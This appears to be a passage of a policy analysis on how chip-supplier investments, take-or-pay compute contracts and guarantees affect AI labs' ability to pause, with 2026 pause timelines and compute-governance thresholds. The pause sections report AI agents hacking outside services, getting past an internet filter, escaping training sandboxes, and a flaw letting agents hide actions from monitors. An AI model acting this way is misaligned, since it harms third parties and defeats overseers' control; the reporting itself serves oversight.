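| Longer time to pay Nvidia's invoices | Published | Little, because labs mostly do not qualify |

### Payments that depend on installing chips

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, a type of agreement that is usually non-binding. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. (Gigawatts here measure the power a data centre can draw, and one is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Under such a deal, a lab that stopped building data centres would stop receiving its investor's money just as its own income was coming under strain.

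The companies never turned this plan into a final contract. Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. It may have paid in stages, since its net purchases of private holdings were only $17.9 billion in the quarter to April 2026. If so, the conditions for each payment are not public. Nvidia's net purchases had reached $31 billion by late July, so it had probably paid most of the money by then and can no longer withhold that part.

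AMD's warrant rewards OpenAI for installing AMD chips. OpenAI earns the first shares when it has deployed one gigawatt of the chips and the last when it reaches six, and AMD's share price must also hit rising targets, up to $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If OpenAI paused deployment, it would owe AMD nothing under the warrant, but it would wait longer for shares that amount to a very large discount on the chips. It could pause training and keep earning the shares if it continued installing AMD chips to answer users' queries.

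### Contracts that Anthropic must pay for anyway

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would supply it on Nvidia chips. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. The companies did not say whether the investments depended on the purchases. Nvidia says in its July report only that its commitments to invest in AI model makers are "subject to certain contingencies".

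Anthropic must pay around $450 billion under cloud agreements with several sellers over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting on its prospectus that Mowshowitz quotes. It owes some of the largest sums "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of its agreement with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic while competing with it.

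| Seller | Amount | Does the seller own part of Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | No stake reported |
| Google | $111 billion | Yes, 13.4% |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Yes, 14.6% |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | Up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | No stake reported |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Yes, a small stake |

The rows add up to $458.5 billion, which suggests that the *Journal*'s total covers all of them. Amazon and Google account for $221 billion. SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, none of which is known to own a stake in Anthropic, account for up to $206.5 billion. Sellers ask for long commitments because they must pay for buildings and chips up front, so they would want them even from a lab in which they owned no shares.

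Anthropic's contracts are also less rigid than the total implies, because it could still give up nearly half of the computing power it expects to buy. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the firm commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more and says the figure could nearly double with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.

An exit clause can matter more than a deal's headline amount. An earlier version of Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital, which cites SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month. If the clause survived, Anthropic's commitment is closer to $9 billion, or three months' fees, than to the headline $120.5 billion. If it did not, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI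 about $37 billion a year, twice what it was paying for all its computing in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, while most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave when they like. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's profit margins if demand slows. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus warns that growth below expectations could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements. Slowing AI development could cause growth to fall below expectations.

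### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for a data-centre campus that OpenAI wanted to rent in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia's shares fell about 5%. Three weeks later the *Journal* reported that Nvidia would begin with only half of the project, at a cost of less than $120 billion, to calm investors worried about its exposure. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, notes that nothing about the campus had changed in between.

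On 17 August 2026, Nvidia signed guarantees of up to $105 billion covering the first 4.25 gigawatts of the 8 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has an option to support the rest (Nvidia, 2026). The remainder of the widely quoted $118 billion total is for other Nvidia partners (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026).

SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, is borrowing money to build the campus, which it will own and rent to an OpenAI affiliate for 20 years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which would mark it as unlikely to default, so SB Energy's lenders want a financially stronger company to guarantee the buildings' value. The published form of the guarantee states that the landlord agreed to the lease only on condition that Nvidia sign the guarantee.

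Nvidia would not simply pay OpenAI's rent if OpenAI missed a month. The published terms set out a longer sequence:

1. A building opens and its guarantee takes effect, which Nvidia does not expect before 2028.
2. OpenAI's affiliate becomes insolvent or fails to pay. The landlord notifies it and Nvidia, and each has time to fix the problem, though Nvidia does not have to.
3. The guarantee is triggered if the default remains, the landlord has the right to end the lease, and it actually intends to do so.
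4. Nvidia checks the claim and chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease, have the landlord find another tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year if it covers certain costs in the meantime.
5. If the landlord recovers less than the building's guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference.

Suppose a building has a guaranteed value of $10 billion and the landlord sells it for $7 billion. Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference, and OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that amount. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. The guarantee therefore protects the landlord and its lenders if OpenAI fails, but it doesn't make OpenAI any freer to stop paying.

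The newsletter writer Perera (2026) reports in *Who Pays First* that SB Energy filed the first signed guarantee, for Building 1, on 19 November. Nvidia and SB Energy blacked out some terms, including how long OpenAI has to make up a missed payment.

The guarantee takes effect only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses payments, so a pause in training or releasing models would not trigger it by itself. Once a building is open, a pause could trigger it indirectly by cutting OpenAI's revenue so much that the company could not pay the rent or chose to abandon the site. If OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price, according to people familiar with the deal cited in the *Journal* article *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, carried by Hindustan Times.

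Nvidia has some say over a slowdown because the landlord and OpenAI's affiliate may not change the lease without Nvidia's written consent, and Nvidia is not liable for any new terms they agree to without it. If OpenAI wanted to pause for a year and SB Energy was willing to postpone some rent, Nvidia could refuse or ask for something in return. Nvidia would have good reason to agree if the alternative was a default that it had to pay for, but less reason if OpenAI could afford the rent and just wanted to build more slowly.

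Lenders would probably not have financed the campus on OpenAI's credit alone, so the guarantee's main effect is that OpenAI now has a 20-year lease. The site must also use Nvidia's systems for those 20 years, with limited exceptions. Kress said in August that frontier labs "are growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", as quoted in Benzinga's *Bill Gates Wants to Hit the Brakes* (2026). Weak credit used to limit how much a lab could promise to spend, and Nvidia has relaxed that limit. Google has also used its financial strength to help labs sign leases, according to the *Journal*.

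### Loans and time to pay

A loan for chips would constrain a lab more than the guarantee does, since the lab would have to repay it on a schedule. The *Journal* reported that Nvidia had discussed helping OpenAI finance chip purchases for its Ohio campus. Dina puts the possible total for the whole campus at $350 billion, presumably mostly from outside investors. There is no public evidence that the companies have signed such a deal. Nvidia has also announced plans with six finance firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, "subject to definitive agreements" (Nvidia).

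Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it can also give customers with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large purchases. Nvidia waits 60 days on average to be paid, which Benzinga mistakenly reported as an extension of its payment terms from 45 days. Labs would rarely qualify for the longer terms. Rating agencies place Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade, and OpenAI has no such rating. The large cloud companies that rent computing power to labs do qualify, so any effect on a lab is indirect.

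Some of Nvidia's support could even make it easier for a lab to give up capacity. Nvidia has promised to pay some smaller cloud companies for capacity they cannot rent out. Those companies would therefore lose less if a lab handed back chips, and they may be more willing to release it from its contract. This is an inference, and no lab is known to have given up capacity this way.

### How long a lab's cash would last

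A hypothetical lab has $70 billion of revenue a year, close to Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. The lab must pay $100 billion a year for computing power under take-or-pay contracts and has $40 billion in cash. Before staff and all other costs, it is short $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month, so its cash lasts 16 months.

Months of cash = cash ÷ ((yearly compute bill − yearly revenue) ÷ 12)

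If the lab delays its next models and loses 20% of its revenue, it takes in $56 billion, falls short by $3.7 billion a month and runs out of cash in about 11 months.

| Case | Revenue a year | Compute bill a year | Cash | Months it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | $70 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 16 |
| Delayed models cut revenue by 20% | $56 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 11 |
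| Delayed models cut revenue by half | $35 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 7 |
| 20% cut, half the contracts deferred | $56 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | No shortfall while the deferral lasts |
| 20% cut, $30 billion of new shares sold | $56 billion | $100 billion | $70 billion | 19 |
| 20% cut, $30 billion of new shares and $20 billion a year of new contracts | $56 billion | $120 billion | $70 billion | 13 |
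| 20% cut, $20 billion of training compute moved to paying users | $86 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 34 |

Deferring payments on half the contracts changes the result most. The lab would then take in $6 billion a year more than it paid out, and deferring 44% would be enough to break even. But after a one-year pause, the lab would have $46 billion in cash and owe $50 billion in postponed payments. If it had to pay them all the next year, on top of the usual $100 billion, and its revenue had only recovered to $70 billion, it would run out of money in about seven months. If the sellers instead added the payments to the end of the contract, the pause would cost the lab little. Whether a lab can afford a pause may therefore depend on terms like these, which labs negotiate when they sign.

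The example leaves out growth, which labs rely on to pay these bills. If the hypothetical lab's revenue grew by 45% in a quarter, as Anthropic's did between the second and third quarters of 2026, its annualized revenue would rise from $70 billion to more than $100 billion, eliminating the shortfall. A lab that pauses may get into financial trouble even if it keeps all its customers, because it has already committed to spending money it expected from new ones.

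OpenAI's published numbers suggest a similar gap between commitments and income. ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* reported in mid-2026 that the company's revenue was about $2 billion a month and that its data-centre commitments might reach $600 billion by 2030, or about $133 billion a year over four and a half years. The article also relays a forecast of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and $44 billion of cumulative losses through to 2028, but these figures look out of date because they assume 2026 revenue of $13 billion, about half the pace the article reports. Reuters has reported that OpenAI does not expect a profit until 2030.

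Little of this appears as debt in OpenAI's accounts. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. Landlords and cloud companies do the building, often with borrowed money, and OpenAI promises to pay them over many years. These commitments make it harder for OpenAI to stop than its debts alone would suggest.

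### When supplier money gives a lab more time

The case for supplier investment is that a lab with plenty of cash can afford to delay a model. Dividends are optional and shareholders cannot demand their money back, so selling $30 billion of new shares gives the hypothetical lab eight more months. The benefit shrinks if the investor also wants the lab to buy more, and it disappears if the new contracts cost more than $33 billion a year.

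Real deals can fall well short of that point. Anthropic's November 2025 agreement offered it up to $15 billion in return for $30 billion of purchases. Assuming the purchases are spread over five years, they would cost $6 billion a year, and a deal like that would lengthen the hypothetical lab's time from 11 months to 13. The lab would pay out twice what it received over the full five years, so the deal would help most with a short pause early in the contract.

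Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position than the hypothetical lab. It had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its public offering brought in another $81.3 billion, for a total of about $213 billion before anything it has earned or spent since. Its firm commitments average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Payments will be higher in the early years because of SpaceXAI, but even at $80 billion a year, the money would cover these commitments for more than two and a half years with no revenue. Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs and repay its bonds, but it could afford a pause of several months, so lack of cash is unlikely to be the reason if it does not take one.

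A lab can also use its chips for something else. Under a take-or-pay contract it owes the same amount whether the chips train a new model, answer users' queries or run safety tests, so moving them to safety research costs nothing extra, and moving them to paying users could bring in money. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin in 2025 was 33%, according to figures in the ITWeb article. At that margin, $20 billion of computing power would support about $30 billion of revenue, if computing were the only cost of serving users and there were enough demand. That is how the hypothetical lab in the last row of the table lasts 34 months. Earning that revenue would be harder if customers had begun to prefer a rival's newer model, though the lab might also rent the chips to someone else while computing power stays scarce.

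Take-or-pay contracts still weaken one reason to pause, which is that a lab paying only for the computing power it used would save money by training less. If the hypothetical lab could hand back 30% of its computing power during a pause, it would save $30 billion a year, enough to cover its original shortfall. Under take-or-pay it would save nothing, and once the chips are paid for, another training run costs little more than electricity and staff time.

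### Pressure from rivals and other investors

The lab in the worked example would face a shortfall even if no supplier owned shares in it. After its revenue falls 20%, it is short by $44 billion a year, of which $30 billion is the amount by which its contracts already exceeded its revenue and $14 billion comes from lost customers. Customer losses depend mostly on competition. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab that stopped releasing models for half a year while its rivals continued might lose far more than 20%. If every lab paused, customers couldn't switch to a rival's newer model, and the loss would probably be smaller.

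Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter gives a rough idea of this sensitivity. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when OpenAI's models had improved and customers disliked some of Anthropic's. No one had paused, and Anthropic's revenue still grew, but quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%. By late October the valuation that investors expected at the listing had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, though fears of cheap open models contributed to that as well. (Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion again on its first day of trading.)

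Ordinary shareholders can punish slower growth within weeks, whatever the suppliers want. Suppliers are also a minority of OpenAI's investors. Nvidia contributed $30 billion, about a quarter of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in the funding round it closed in March 2026.

A planned share listing adds pressure to show growth, but a lab can escape that pressure by delaying the listing. When OpenAI filed its draft papers, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 while the company dealt with safety concerns, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. OpenAI still raised about $11 billion privately in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion and has now settled for up to $20 billion in total. Its pauses that autumn may have contributed to the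 smaller round, but investors had many other reasons for caution.

Labs name most of these pressures in the risk factors they disclose. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns that taking precautions its rivals skip "could slow our capability gains". It also admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI, the process that Dario Amodei most wants to slow. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and list almost anything that could go wrong, so a warning there does not mean the company thinks the event is likely. Investors do learn from these warnings that safety work may cost them money, which makes it harder for them to complain later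 that they weren't told.

In a document it gave to investors early in 2026, OpenAI named Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. OpenAI's spokesperson called this standard legal language that the company had used for years. A lab could depend on a chip supplier in the same way. While chips are scarce, a supplier that wanted a lab to keep building could threaten to sell its next shipment to a rival, even if it owned no shares in the lab. No supplier is known to have made that threat to a lab that was considering a slowdown.

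## Have labs with supplier investors slowed down anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 while chip suppliers owned shares in them. OpenAI halted some of its training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and later put off training its next large model until January 2027 at the earliest. Supplier investment therefore doesn't prevent a lab from pausing briefly. But the labs kept buying chips during these pauses, so they are weak evidence about what a supplier would do if a lab stopped long enough to cancel orders.

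Most of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), one stage of training. A lab first *pretrains* a model on enormous amounts of text, in a long run on many chips. In RL, the model then practises tasks such as writing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model can do damage during RL because it often needs to run code or use other tools.

| Lab and date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
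|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | Sales of other Claude models |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking tests and higher-risk RL | Several weeks for the RL | Model releases, including one on 1 September |
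| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported at the time | Sales of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Current products and safety research |

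### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI first paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it attacked its own research systems to find weak points and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

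OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also put more computing power into studying how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may have moved some of the chips it took off training to that research.

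On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

OpenAI ended this pause on 1 October, when it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access from its training environments. It says it found no easy way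 for agents to have escaped without its monitors detecting them.

By the time OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it had been training again for about three weeks, twice the length of the pause. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

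Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Competition like this is a good reason for a lab to keep a pause short, even if no supplier owns a stake in the lab.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported that month, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Unlike stopping training, withholding a finished model loses a supplier few sales, because OpenAI has already used the chips. But the lab gives up revenue, and its shares may be worth less.

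The shelving is therefore a better test of whether a supplier's shares keep a lab from slowing down, and OpenAI went ahead with it. But Nvidia's stake gave it little reason to object, because the potential loss was small. If the delay had cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 5%, the stake would have lost about $1.5 billion, roughly Nvidia's gross profit for two days that autumn.

### Would a supplier have objected?

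Nvidia had no obvious reason to oppose OpenAI's two training pauses. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in September that a lab that had lost control of its work should stop, and both pauses followed incidents of that kind. He did object to labs agreeing to slow down together.

OpenAI didn't need Nvidia's approval to stop a training run, as far as the published terms of their deals show. Nvidia can refuse changes to the lease on OpenAI's Ohio campus, but stopping a run doesn't change the lease. Amazon, Google and Nvidia hold Anthropic shares that carry no vote on such decisions.

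A supplier could still have complained in private. The labs gave security and alignment as their reasons for stopping and restarting, and they would have had little reason to mention an investor's complaint. Their explanations therefore don't show whether suppliers said nothing or complained without success.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 came before Amodei's first essay on pacing. In October he wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article about Anthropic's slowdown, quotes the remark.

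In August 2026, Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing the August post.

On 30 November Amodei announced the latest delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied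 by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on frontier models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI estimates cited by Yeni Şafak put open models about four months behind closed ones, so six weeks is about a third of that gap. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that moving researchers to safety work was a further sacrifice.

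Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can tell what Anthropic gave up, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic had already told investors about one of "more than a month" in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing models, with Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. Independent evaluators could in principle check the dates, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

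Two weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus, which disclosed the delay, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Broadcom still committed to buy $23.5 billion of its shares between them. They may have thought the delay prudent or too short to matter. But most of them had been negotiating for weeks or had earlier commitments to honour, so the purchases don't show that they approved of it.

The delay probably didn't reduce the chip suppliers' sales. Anthropic's payments under its agreement with SpaceXAI rise to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Hindustan Times reports that the company expected this in December, in the middle of the delay. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $4.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it is pretraining a model.

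### A shorter wait than Amodei wants for everyone

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei presents this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

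He wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap between that and Anthropic's own 14 days to investors who want new models quickly. That is plausible, but it does not single out suppliers among the investors, and competition would produce the same gap. A lab with a lead of a few months could lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone, while a rule for every lab would roughly preserve their relative positions.

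In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock by the close that day. Part of the rise may also have been a rebound, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

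### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The best evidence that labs are becoming less willing to stop is a change in Anthropic's rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic cited competition, not pressure from suppliers, as its reason.

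The timing gives little reason to doubt this. Anthropic first made the promise in September 2023, the month Amazon announced its first investment, and kept it for more than two years while Amazon and Google put in billions more. Nvidia agreed to invest only three months before the change, which is consistent with its money having influenced the decision. But Nvidia bought about 1% of the company and got no say in choosing directors, and Anthropic had other sources of chips.

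Suppliers may still have contributed to the competition Anthropic cited. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, the same month the new policy took effect. Money that helps one lab train faster gives the others a reason to keep up, so a supplier can make a lab less willing to pause even if it has no stake in that lab. The policy change does not show how much this mattered, since OpenAI had other investors and Anthropic must have been drafting the policy before the deal closed.

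Anthropic later did more than its weakened policy appears to require. It delayed pretraining by six weeks even though, by its own account, it had at most a few months' lead in November. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did, and the delay is at least a small exception. The loss of the promise would matter more if a serious danger called for a long stop, because outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a commitment to delay a model, though Amodei can still choose to.

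### Criticising an investor in public

In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling advanced chips to Chinese customers was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jacobs says many people took this as an attack on Nvidia. Anthropic therefore criticised its new investor on the subject of its largest political campaign.

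Amodei has not softened his position on chip controls since Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. At the end of that month, he endorsed three bills to tighten the controls, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

Opposing a chip supplier over export controls is easy for Anthropic, because the controls weaken its Chinese rivals and cost it nothing. Anthropic can also run Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips, so a dispute with Nvidia would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a lab that relied on Nvidia alone. Slowing down is harder, because it costs the lab money as well as the supplier.

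The labs disagreed with Nvidia on that subject too. Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for pacing within hours, although Nvidia was by then a large shareholder in OpenAI and had guaranteed part of the Ohio campus. Both labs also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees at AI labs. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits could eventually reduce demand for chips. But endorsements require much less sacrifice than pauses, and Lotz notes that both labs have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

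### Labs without an outside supplier as shareholder

If money from chip suppliers were the main obstacle to restraint, labs without it, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, should slow down more readily. DeepMind belongs to Google, which designs its own chips, so no outside supplier has a stake in how fast it works. Meta buys many of its chips from Nvidia but pays for them largely with advertising income.

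Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested in those remarks that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Meta was thus willing to hold back a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but was more opposed to joint restraint than the two labs that chip suppliers had invested in. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, supported pacing. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon but launched it during OpenAI's September pause.

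The labs with supplier money announced at least as much restraint as the labs without it, but this doesn't show that supplier money makes labs more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic paused partly because their own agents had attacked other organisations, and Anthropic had to tell investors about its delay because it was selling shares to the public. Google and Meta may have slowed internal work without announcing it.

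The comparison suggests that long contracts and weak credit are not the only obstacles to slowing down. Google and Meta could afford a long pause more easily than Anthropic, which earns nearly all its money from AI, but neither has proposed pausing alone. Mint attributes the lack of a collective slowdown to competition, an explanation that applies to all four labs regardless of who their shareholders are.

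### Why a long pause would be a harder test

The 2026 pauses were too short to cost Nvidia much, even on pessimistic assumptions. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. Research and development took about five-sevenths of OpenAI's compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If OpenAI had stopped all of that work during the pauses and cut its chip orders to match, its orders for the year would have fallen by about 5%. Nvidia expects labs to provide about a quarter of its business next year. If OpenAI accounted for half of that quarter, Nvidia would have lost about 0.6% of its data-centre sales and about $2 billion in gross profit.

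A 10% fall in sales for a year, as in the worked example, would cost Nvidia $32 billion. OpenAI's pauses probably cost Nvidia far less than $2 billion, because OpenAI stopped only some of its work, could use the chips for other jobs and had signed contracts for years ahead. Other customers were also waiting for any chips OpenAI gave up.

When OpenAI stopped training in 2026, it did not ask to postpone deliveries or hand back capacity. A year-long pause, however, might leave it with more computing power than it could use, and it would then want to do one or the other. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the landlords would have to agree, and each could refuse or ask for something in return.

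Anthropic's delay could become the next test if it is extended in January. Another six weeks would further reduce Anthropic's lead over rivals, but its payments to SpaceXAI would continue at the same rate, and its suppliers would still have little reason to intervene.

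## Can rules based on computing power work if chip suppliers resist them?

Some of these rules can work. A government can require labs to test their largest models, and a chip supplier that dislikes the rule has few ways to obstruct it. It is harder to require chips to show where they are or what work they are doing, because only the companies that design them can build in such checks. In 2025 Nvidia argued against built-in controls that could disable a chip, and in March 2026 its trade association opposed compulsory location checks. That November Nvidia began requiring location checks from some foreign customers, days before Jensen Huang had to testify to Congress about smuggling.

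### Why regulators look to chips

*Compute governance* means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or conditioning access to the chips that train it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to control than anything else a lab needs. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in large buildings, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so governments can deny people access to them. Officials can count chips and total the operations they perform each second. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips. Training data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another.

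Because so few companies make AI chips, a regulator has only a short list to inspect, but those companies also have influence. If dozens of firms made comparable chips, officials who doubted one firm's claim that a rule was unworkable could ask another. In practice they have to ask Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, knows more than any official about what they can do, and would have to build any new control into them. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that chip manufacturers were among the strongest critics of export controls.

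### From a threshold to chips and days

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must meet further requirements. Neither law limits the size of the models a lab may train.

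A threshold becomes easier to picture as a number of chips running for a number of days:

Days = threshold ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of top speed × 86,400)

Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time during training waiting for data. If an H100 averages 40% of its peak rate, it does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations in a day (86,400 seconds), and a lab with 10,000 of them reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

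| Training compute | 16 chips | 760 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (proposed international ban) | 5 years | 38 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 50 years | 1 year | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 500 years | 10.5 years | 293 days | 29 days |

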